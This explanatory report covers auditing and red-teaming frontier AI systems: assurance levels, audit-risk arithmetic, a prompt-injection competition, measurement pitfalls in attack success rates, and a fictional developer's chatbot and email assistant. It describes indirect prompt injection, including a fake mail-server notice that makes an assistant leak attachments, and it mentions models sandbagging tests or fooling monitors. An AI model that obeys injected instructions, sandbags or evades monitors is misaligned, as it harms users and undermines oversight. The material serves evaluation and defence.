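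Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that companies have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information from such reports. The outside evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions. The developer would make a senior employee formally accountable for its response, publish a list of the recommendations it intends to adopt, and report on its progress. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

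Three months later, Pellam has retired the smaller filter, and the auditor tests the app again, using new requests in case Pellam has trained its filter on the old ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiding distinctive marker text, called "canary" data, in a test set so that auditors can later check whether a model has been trained on that set.

### What each level misses

The Pellam audit tested the model and its filter, checked the live system, and reviewed management decisions. Gomez and colleagues distinguish the same three levels, and auditing only one of them leaves gaps.

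| Level | What the auditor examines at Pellam | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How often the model and its filter stop dangerous requests, including disguised ones | Whether a thief could copy the weights, and whether anyone would notice an attack |
| System | Whether logs record attempts, alerts reach staff, abusive accounts get closed and the weights are secure | How often attacks succeed, and whether releasing the model was a sound decision |
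| Governance | Who can stop a release, what they knew and whether they followed the company's policy | Whether the filter, the alerts and the security controls work |

Testing the model alone is not enough. Suppose a filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent. A user who can try 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100). If the system closes an account after three attempts, the chance is about 3 percent. The filter is the same in both cases, so only a system-level check would reveal the difference. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from each refusal, so a patient attacker may do better than this.

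Governance checks are the cheapest and stay valid longest, because reporting lines change less often than models do. But they can be badly misleading. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident-response policies when attackers broke into its systems in 2017 through known vulnerabilities it had not patched. Model tests measure dangerous abilities most directly, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, as people discover new ways around the safeguards.

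Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to look at computing hardware as well. If a developer can't account for a large share of its computing power, it may have poor records or be running an undisclosed model.

### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an auditor can make an abstraction error, judging a whole company by one part of it.

Portfolio blindness comes from auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer may have dozens of variants of a model, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The auditor at Pellam never tested the drug company's version or the staff version. A good result for the app would not apply to either version, but a hurried reader of the public summary might assume that it did.

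Configuration drift means that the settings around a model differ from those the auditor tested, or change afterwards. Pellam's smaller filter is one example. A developer can also connect a search tool, relax a threshold or rewrite the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Such changes can alter the model's behaviour a good deal, even though the model itself stays the same.

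A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. Pellam's model might refuse to explain how to make a pathogen, yet answer five innocent-looking questions in separate chats whose answers together explain it. A model can also become dangerous when a developer lets it use a series of tools over a long task. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies. The number of parts that pass is therefore a poor measure of the whole system's safety.

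A company may also protect its public interface well, with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave the storage for its model weights exposed. A thief who copied Pellam's weights could run the model without any filter, so the block rate would no longer matter. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen, and they think other thefts have probably gone unreported.

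Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole. They admit that this is hard in practice, and an auditor with twelve weeks and one claim to check can't do it. A narrow audit is still useful if the auditor states the assumptions needed to apply the result more widely. For Pellam, one of those assumptions is that no other version of the model is easier to misuse.

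### How much testing is enough?

Financial auditors have a formula for planning their work:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean report despite a material problem, meaning one serious enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report. Inherent risk is the chance that such a problem would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it.

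Suppose Pellam's auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 percent. The product is new and the subject dangerous, so the auditor sets inherent risk at 0.8. Pellam's controls look moderately good, and the auditor sets control risk at 0.5. Then

0.05 = 0.8 × 0.5 × detection risk

detection risk = 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125

The auditor's tests may miss at most 12.5 percent of the material problems that get past Pellam's controls. In the earlier sampling example, an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls and spots 80 percent of the faults in them misses 68 percent of all faults. With Pellam's other figures, that miss rate would put audit risk at about 27 percent.

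One piece of evidence can also change how much testing the formula requires. When the auditor learns that Pellam's managers approve changes after the fact, the controls look weaker. If control risk rises to 0.9, the tests must miss no more than 6.9 percent of problems, so the auditor has to test more.

In AI, all three inputs are hard to estimate. Accountants can draw on long experience with thousands of similar companies, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and each new model can do things that earlier ones could not. Control risk can rise without any change at the company, because attackers keep inventing new methods. To measure detection risk, an auditor would need to know how many problems the tests missed, and some models may deliberately do badly in tests (sandbagging).

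It is also unclear what counts as a material problem. Accountants usually set the threshold as a sum of money. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much AI safety research still assumes people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it, which gives auditors no measure on which to base a threshold.

An error in one input produces a proportional error in the result. If the auditor assumes a control risk of 0.5 when it is really 0.9, the true audit risk is 9 percent instead of 5. The inputs may also rise together, since a model that can fool an auditor's tests can probably fool the company's monitors too. The formula is still a good guide to where an auditor should test harder, but publishing a figure of "5 percent audit risk" for a frontier developer would suggest more precision than anyone has.

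### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors in other fields usually offer one of two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to a low level and states the conclusion positively, for example "the safeguards met the criteria". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, much of it asking questions and reviewing documents, and reports only that they found nothing to suggest a failure.

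The level of assurance depends on access as well as effort. Gomez and colleagues note that an auditor needs a minimum of information to give reasonable assurance and can offer only limited assurance without it. An auditor of model safeguards who can't see technical evidence should say so and explain how this affects the conclusion.

There are four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and at each higher level the auditor relies less on a frontier developer's unverified claims. The readiness column gives Brundage and colleagues' estimates from January 2026.

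| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, plus the model's intermediate reasoning and a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Possible now; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems, sample logs, safety documents, decision records and incident history | Re-running a sample of internal tests, extensive red-teaming, interviews across departments, matching tested models to deployed ones | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
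| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, and any process or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | AAL-3 access plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several independent teams, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

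At AAL-1, an auditor can find glaring problems, such as a model that readily writes working attack code, but accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. Some other professions would not call such brief work an audit. Brundage and colleagues include this level because it still provides better evidence than a developer's own assessment. They count METR's 2025 review for Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits.

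An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch carelessness, selective reporting of test results and gaps between policy and practice. But the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone and that the areas sampled are typical, so they could miss a secret training run.

At AAL-3, an auditor should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is for when the auditor must assume that a well-funded company or government is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues draw on arms control and suggest that AAL-4 might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, so their 2027 dates depend on heavy investment in research.

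The Pellam audit used several AAL-2 methods, including re-run tests, interviews and the comparison with the live system. It would probably still fall short of AAL-2, because the auditor checked only one claim about two products and AAL-2 requires a broader look at the company's practices.

### Has anyone completed an AAL-2 audit?

No audit published by early December 2026 appears to carry the AAL-2 label, though a confidential one could exist. Some of the closest candidates are embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe two from 2026. In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,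 investigated the Hugging Face break-in and spent six days on site at OpenAI.

Both assessments were too short and too narrow for AAL-2. At OpenAI, the evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Longer engagements have since begun. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. This engagement could become an AAL-2 audit if it lasts for months and covers enough of the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement did not provide the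 employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September.

More audits should follow. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

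## What does a red team do, and what can its results show?

Auditors use red-teaming as one of their methods, but developers also red-team their models on their own, and the practice is much older than AI.

### From war games to chatbots

Armies and religious bodies were asking people to think like an opponent hundreds of years ago, but the name "red team" dates from the Cold War. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), by the 1960s the US military used "red team" for the group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and "blue team" for the group that represented the United States.

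Computer security specialists borrowed the term "red team" for groups that copy a real attacker's tactics and try to get into a particular network or building. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the term then passed to AI, where testers usually receive a list of things a model is not supposed to do and try different ways of making it do them. It is clear whether a security red team got into a building, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer counts as a failure.

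Official and industry definitions leave that question open. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and added that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of this work. *What is Red Teaming?*, published the same year by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, defines it as any structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team as evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse.

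The definitions differ on whether anyone has to play the attacker. The executive order described this as the usual practice, while the forum's definition doesn't mention it. Most participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 thought that red-teaming involves adversarial methods. Other researchers disagree, because the term now also covers safety tests in which nobody imitates an adversary.

They also differ on what counts as a finding. The forum includes harmful capabilities, so a test of how much chemistry a model knows could count as red-teaming. CSET calls testing a system to learn what it can do "capability elicitation", and complains that people use that term and "red-teaming" interchangeably. Microsoft's first "red-teaming" of GPT-4, in 2022, was partly capability elicitation. More than 20 Microsoft specialists explored the model without the company's safeguards to learn what it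 could do and where it might fail.

*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The result shows how well the models can hack, but not whether a criminal could get the same help from the public product, because that depends on the product's safeguards.

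The confusion matters most when a test finds nothing. If a model gives no useful help with a weapon, it may have refused, or it may be unable to help. CSET suggests testing a version without safeguards alongside the normal one. Suppose testers get dangerous answers from the version without safeguards in 80 of 100 tries and from the normal version in 2. The safeguards are then preventing most of the dangerous answers, and a way around them would be serious. If the version without safeguards also gives only 2, the number is low because the model lacks the ability, and the next model may be more capable.

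Neither test shows whether a dangerous answer would help anyone in practice. As *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out, red-team exercises end once harmful content appears. Researchers study practical help through uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a trial that compared novices using several frontier models on biosecurity tasks with novices who had only internet search.

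### An exercise from start to finish

Suppose Pellam, the fictional developer in the audit example, wants to red-team a new version of its chatbot before release. It starts with a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, skills and access. Pellam's attacker wants help making a pathogen, has a biology degree and two weeks, and can use a paid account but can't see the model's weights. If Pellam were instead worried about a stranger hiding instructions in a web page that the chatbot reads, it would need a different exercise.

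Pellam then chooses six biologists and four people who are good at getting around filters, half of them from outside the company. Biologists alone might give up at the first refusal, and filter specialists alone might not notice a wrong answer.

The rules of engagement set out which version the team may attack, for how long and with what access. Pellam forbids its testers to touch other customers' data or try anything in a laboratory, and they must store dangerous answers on an isolated computer. The testers adjust their approach as the model responds, which they couldn't do with a fixed list of questions. They log failed attempts as well as successful ones, because Pellam needs both to calculate a success rate.

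The team also needs to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts, as *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises. At Pellam, an answer counts if it gives specific help that a standard textbook does not. Two biologists judge each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements.

Oathout and colleagues rate severity by scoring the request and the response separately. If a user announces a plan to poison people and the model replies with a paragraph of school biology, the finding is minor. A working procedure given in response to a vaguely worded question is much worse. They also count it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request.

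After Pellam retrains its filter, the team repeats the attempts that worked and tries new variations. The team also sends ordinary homework questions to check that the filter hasn't become too strict. One successful attempt doesn't show how common a problem is, so Pellam can use it to build a larger test that measures this. Microsoft did the same when it red-teamed Bing Chat, its first product built on GPT-4. More than 50 specialists tested the product in weekly rounds, and other staff built larger tests from the examples the specialists found.

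### Experts, crowds and machines

Experts are most useful when only a specialist can tell whether an answer is dangerous. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, who used a version of its model without the usual monitoring. Anthropic's staff taught them how to get past the model's refusals. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals in fields from chemistry to law to test GPT-4. Such teams are small, and whoever picks the members in effect decides which risks they will look for.

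Public events bring in many more people. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company was offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to break the safeguards of leading AI models. But crowds with limited time tend to focus on harms that are easy to produce. In some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, testers with a time limit kept returning to one kind of harm because the model produced it readily, and they may never have tried harder ones.

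In automated red-teaming, an attacking model writes an attack, the target model responds, and a judging model scores the response. In many systems, the attacker uses the score to revise its attack. Google DeepMind tried an early form on its Gopher model, generating about 500,000 opening questions, far more than a human team could write. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent commercial version. Beam's developer hired Gray Swan, whose attacking models try each scenario up to 200 times. Either a language model grades the result against a list of criteria, or a fixed program checks the state of the system afterwards.

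Automated red-teaming still misses a lot. *GreyZone* (2026) tested four automated services on 46 attack scenarios in ten applications, and together they covered only 18. Human testers remain useful for the rest, and people also have to decide what the attacking model should look for.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

One of the largest recent exercises tested AI agents, which are models that can act by using software tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan with government institutes and AI developers. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models from late 2025 for a share of $40,000.

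The threat model was indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider controls part of something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and hides instructions in it. Each of the 41 scenarios had an ordinary task for the agent and a harmful action for the attacker to cause. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a critical deadline notice as read.

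To win, a participant usually had to make the agent take the harmful action without the user noticing. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final message revealed the attack. Participants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't pick a target by reputation.

They made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. Every model failed at least once, and the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also replayed a sample of successful attacks on the other models. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time, which suggests that the models share some weaknesses.

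These rates don't predict how often attacks will succeed in real use. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages a real attacker often lacks. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's reply within a conversation. A few skilled participants also influenced the results disproportionately. Staff of several companies whose models were in the contest, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, co-wrote the paper.

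### Attack success rates

The success rate in the same contest is much higher when counted by scenario instead of by attempt. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35 percent, although only one attempt in 200 succeeded. An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), had about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 percent. Its published average, which counts user sessions instead of attempts, was 12.7 percent. The rate approached 100 percent for most models when attackers had ten queries.

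Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates can be compared only if they stand for the same quantity and each exercise measures that quantity accurately. They found that well-known studies often fail to meet one of these conditions.

Repetition is a common way to break the first. As in the earlier filter example, a 1 percent chance of success per independent attempt gives a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But two very different models can both have an average failure rate of 1 percent. In the table, model A has a 1 percent chance of failing each time it receives any dangerous request, while model B always fails on one dangerous request in a hundred and never on the others.

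| Attempts at each request | Requests that succeed at least once, model A | Requests that succeed at least once, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 1% |

The last row matches a real comparison. One study reported that its attack method succeeded on 89 percent of requests, compared with 31 percent for an established rival. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method was given 392 attempts at each request, while the study judged only one response for the rival. In their own test on an older model, repeating unaltered requests 50 times gave a success rate of 83 percent. The best of 17 more elaborate methods had scored 88 percent in another study, which used a slightly different judge.

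Errors by the judge can break the second condition. If *α* is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports is, on average,

reported rate = *t* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*)

where *t* is the share of real successes the judge recognises and *f* is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against two models, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the answers from each. With *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 for one model, the reported rate is 60 percent. With *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 for the other, it is 46 percent. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. False alarms matter even more when real successes are rare. If attacks succeed 1 percent of the time and the judge has *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05, it reports almost 6 percent.

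The requests may be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of "harmful" requests that included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that only one of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so. A high success rate on such a set mostly shows that the model answers harmless questions.

The testers' instructions also affect the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one attacking model 45 versions of its instructions, adapted from five real exercises, and launched 22,500 attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded 18.3 percent of the time when the instructions named a broad type of harm, 16.1 percent when they named a narrower type and 17.3 percent when they named one specific harm. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the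 instructions contained examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because whether the instructions had examples depended on the original template, and the templates also differed in other ways.

Rates are easier to compare when one team puts the same requests to every model. Oathout and colleagues, who work for the testing company Scale AI, sent the models 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for the two best closed models. Differences in the judge's accuracy are unlikely to explain so large a gap, though they could explain a gap of two or three percentage points.

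A high attack success rate can still be uninformative about safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a method that succeeds 90 percent of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, so its results can't tell them apart. Although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a run with no successes doesn't rule one out, and by Kaur's calculations it is very weak evidence about rare harms.

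### The "security theater" criticism

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues argued that offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", a term for measures that reassure people without protecting them. They had reviewed six exercises, most of them by leading developers, and 104 research papers. They criticised three things in particular:

- **Scope.** Many exercises had vague aims, and there was no agreement on what red-teaming should cover or who should do it.
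- **Reporting.** Only half of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour that testers found, and none came with a full account of costs.
- **Follow-up.** Testers found problems in all six cases, but no developer decided against releasing its model. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems.

Despite the reviewers' criticism, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour in all six cases that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The reviewers saw only what companies had made public, so some developers may have done better work in private. They proposed questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as what threat it covers, what resources the testers have and who is responsible for the fixes.

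The best exercises are now better scoped. The 2026 agent competition had a written threat model, a defined harmful action in each scenario and published rules for judging success. International standards bodies have been working on guidance for AI red-teaming since April 2025, but the German standards institute DIN still lists it as a project on its *Artificial intelligence* page. More outsiders now take part. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, describes a Microsoft alliance with universities and regional experts. But coverage remains uneven. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that red teams still concentrate on risks that are easy to measure, appear in regulations or have caused public controversy.

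Some exercises are better reported. The competition's organisers published most of their testing software, and the Beam report gives the number of attempts and the grading method. But when Feffer and colleagues returned to the subject in 2026 and reviewed 228 exercises and methods, they found reports that mentioned red-teaming without describing the testers' instructions. Since instructions affect success rates, readers can't interpret results reported without them.

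Follow-up on red teams' findings has improved least. The competition's organisers gave each participating developer the attacks that worked on its own models, so developers could fix the weaknesses but didn't have to. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, discusses red teams that test AI companies' defences against theft and sabotage. It reports that organisations frequently give these teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack and have no way to make anyone fix the problems the teams find.

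## How do audits and red-teaming differ?

An auditor judges an AI system or its developer against stated criteria, while a red team looks for ways to make the system fail. The table lists the differences that usually follow from this, though many real projects combine features of both.

| | Audit | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the system or company meet the standard? | Can someone make the system fail, and how? |
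| Criteria | A law, standard, policy or claim, with a pass mark set in advance | A definition of what counts as a failure |
| Test cases | Chosen to represent everything the conclusion covers | Chosen because they seem likely to cause a failure |
| Stance toward the developer | Sceptical and impartial | Hostile to the system, often helpful to the developer |
| Evidence | Tests, logs, documents and interviews | Records of attempted attacks |
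| Independence | Essential, even for internal auditors | Useful, but not essential |
| Output | A conclusion, with its scope and level of assurance | A set of failures and how to reproduce them |
| Who relies on it | Customers, regulators, insurers and others outside the company | Mainly the people who will fix the system |

### The question and the criteria

Suppose Pellam, the fictional developer, also sells an assistant that reads customers' email and acts on it. A hospital considering the assistant needs an audit to find out whether it leaks private documents rarely enough to be acceptable. Pellam's engineers need a red team to find out how an outsider could make it leak one, so that they can fix the weakness.

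Bogen compares New York City's bias audits of hiring tools with the exploratory red-teaming that companies do before a release. Unlike those audits, the red-teaming is internal, very broad, and early enough for the developer to act on the findings. In her view, which method is better depends on the goal.

The hospital's auditor needs a pass mark, such as a leak on fewer than 1 percent of emails, to judge whether the result is good enough. The red team only needs to know what counts as a leak. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that red-teaming works best when everyone can agree that the testers have found a flaw. A model that reveals a hidden credit card number has clearly failed, but people will argue about whether a model has been "fair" unless they agree on a precise meaning beforehand.

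The choice of which failures to count can reverse a comparison between models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, on 9,000 responses each. About 6 percent of gpt-oss's responses were gibberish, and almost none of Gemma's were. But Gemma failed to refuse about 14 percent of the time, substantially more often than gpt-oss. Gemma therefore ranks higher than gpt-oss if only gibberish counts as a failure, but lower if only missing refusals count. A red team can report both problems, whereas an auditor has to decide in advance how much each one matters.

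### Choosing the test cases

An auditor who wants to know how often Pellam's assistant leaks documents should test it on a random sample of the emails that customers receive. A red team would waste its time on most of those emails, so it writes new ones designed to cause a leak and drops any approach that isn't working.

This is why a red team's success rate is a poor guide to how often a system fails in ordinary use. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2023, more than 2,200 people took 50-minute turns attacking eight language models. According to Friedler and colleagues, judges accepted about half of the submissions as real vulnerabilities. That share is not the models' failure rate in ordinary conversations, because the participants were trying to break them and chose which attempts to submit.

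Auditors sometimes choose hard cases on purpose too, as Pellam's auditor did when testing the chatbot's filter. The auditor would need a separate random sample to estimate how often the filter fails for ordinary customers.

### Stance, evidence and independence

A red team acts as an adversary, often while working for the developer. Brundage and colleagues point to penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its computer systems. The testers think like attackers, but they work with the company through repeated rounds of attack and repair. An auditor doesn't have to attack anything, but shouldn't rely on the company's word for anything important.

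Audits and red-teaming also differ in the evidence they can use. Pellam's red team could make the assistant leak a document without learning whether a manager knew about the weakness and released the product anyway. An auditor could find that out from emails and interviews.

Independence matters less for a red team than for an auditor because other people can check a successful attack themselves. If a Pellam engineer finds an email that makes the assistant leak, anyone with the same version can test it by sending that email. But if the team reports that it found nothing, readers have to trust that the testers were competent and really tried. They need the same trust in an auditor who reports that a company meets a standard, which is usually the result the company wants.

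### The output and its readers

A red team mainly produces a list of things to fix, while an auditor mainly produces a judgement that other people will act on, so the auditor has to make clear what that judgement covers. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it committed to publishing a further review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinions. A red team has less need to do this, because later changes to a product don't alter the fact that an attack worked on an earlier version.

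People tend to expect too much from both audits and red-teaming. CSET observes that when a company says it will red-team a model for safety, people often assume the model will be safe afterwards. But red-teaming only measures the problem, and somebody else has to fix it. Financial auditors face a similar difficulty, which Brundage and colleagues call the "expectations gap". The public believes a clean audit guarantees that there was no fraud, while auditors promise less than that.

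### What a failure proves

A successful attack shows that at least one input makes the system fail, regardless of how the testers came up with it or how many attempts failed first. But if a red team spends a week on Pellam's assistant without causing a leak, the assistant may be well protected, or the testers may have been unskilled or looked in the wrong places.

An auditor can support a bounded claim, such as "on emails like those that customers received in March, the assistant leaks a document less than 1 percent of the time". If the auditor tests a random sample of those emails and finds no leaks, that is evidence for the claim, because a random sample represents the emails it came from. But the claim can be true even if the assistant leaks a document in rare cases.

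The wording of an audit's criterion determines whether a single failure is enough to disprove a claim. If Pellam says that its assistant never leaks a document, one leak disproves the claim, and a red team may be the most efficient way to find one. If Pellam says that leaks occur on fewer than 1 percent of emails, one leak does not disprove the claim, and the auditor has to estimate the leak rate.

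### No failures in 300 tests

If the auditor runs the assistant on 300 randomly chosen customer emails and sees no leaks, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the leak rate is below about 1 percent. As with Pellam's filter, a true rate of 1 percent would produce no leaks in 300 tests less than 5 percent of the time. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. After *n* random tests without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/300, or 1 percent.

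Now suppose that the true rate is 1 in 100,000. The chance that 300 tests would show even one leak is

1 − 0.99999^300 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percent

The auditor would almost certainly see no leaks, and would need to test about 300,000 random emails for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. A rate this low can still do a lot of harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* explains that the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries. If Pellam's assistant handles 10 million emails a day, it leaks about 100 documents a day.

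Researchers run into this limit too. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares a model with a version given extra training on secure examples. Two thousand runs of each typically produced no failures. By the rule of three, that result puts each model's failure rate below about 0.15 percent, but it can't show which model fails less often. Only a far larger set of runs confirmed that the extra training had made failures rarer. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives a more extreme case, a prompt that produces an unsafe answer once in a million tries. Ten responses to that prompt, which the paper uses as an example of a reasonable budget, would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including an unsafe answer.

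A skilled adversary may find the same failure in an afternoon if it has a cause that a person can guess. Say that one ordinary email in 100,000 contains an automatic notice from a mail server asking the recipient to resend an attachment to another address, and that the assistant always complies. A red-teamer who has used indirect prompt injection on other AI agents might try a fake notice within the first few dozen attempts. From then on, the attack works every time. The overall leak rate is

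leak rate = share of emails that contain such a notice × leak rate on those emails

The notice appears in 0.001 percent of ordinary emails and causes a leak every time, so the leak rate for ordinary mail is 1 in 100,000. An attacker writes the notice into every email, which raises the leak rate to 100 percent.

The auditor and the red team are both right. The auditor measured how the assistant handles the mail customers normally receive, and the red team found that someone can make it leak by sending an email written for that purpose. Their findings would conflict only if the auditor had concluded that nobody could make the assistant leak, or if the red team had said that it often leaked in ordinary use.

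The red team's discovery can still affect how long the audit's conclusion stays true. If criminals learned the trick and 2 percent of customers' mail contained fake notices, the leak rate would rise to about 2 percent and the auditor's claim would be false. The auditor should therefore list a change in the kind of mail customers receive among the conditions that would make the claim invalid.

But red teams don't always find rare failures quickly. If the assistant leaked with the same tiny probability on every email, there would be no trick to discover, and an automated attacker would need to send about as many emails as the auditor. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that when AI failures emerge only in rare or critical situations, it is often unclear how a red team should look for them. And if all 300 of a red team's attempts failed, the team couldn't use the rule of three to claim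 a leak rate under 1 percent, because its attempts were not a random sample of ordinary mail or of the attacks that criminals might try.

### Borderline cases

Some projects are hard to classify, usually because they combine the logic of red-teaming with the purpose of an audit, or because someone calls an audit "red-teaming" or vice versa.

Brundage and colleagues want adversarial testing to be a core part of any audit that covers misuse or security. The red team then supplies evidence, and the auditor decides what it means for the criterion. Even an unsuccessful attack can be informative in this setting. Suppose the hospital's standard is that three experienced testers with two weeks and an ordinary account should be unable to extract a document. If three such testers try for two weeks and fail, their failure is direct evidence that the assistant meets the standard. It is little evidence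 about what a larger team could do in six months, which the standard doesn't cover.

**An audit of a company's red-teaming** checks whether the company's testers did a proper job, without the auditor attacking the model. As a checklist, the auditor could use the questions that Feffer and colleagues drew up for planning an exercise, such as which version the team attacked, what counted as success, and how many members came from outside the company. Brundage and colleagues mention an early example, an outside review of the safety tests that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss.

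An auditor can establish whether Pellam's red team followed its plan, but it is harder to judge whether the plan was good enough because experts have no agreed way to grade one. Participants in CSET's December 2024 workshop acknowledged that there were no best practices for AI red-teaming. CSET hopes that people will eventually be able to say that one system "was red-teamed well in comparison to" another.

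*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) lists the red-teaming of GPT-4 among "safety audit efforts". Under a strict definition of an audit, this work was red-teaming with some capability elicitation, because the outside experts OpenAI recruited did not certify that the model met a standard. The paper uses "audit" more broadly, to mean either verifying that a system meets requirements or giving an account of what is happening inside it. Red-teaming can contribute to such an account.

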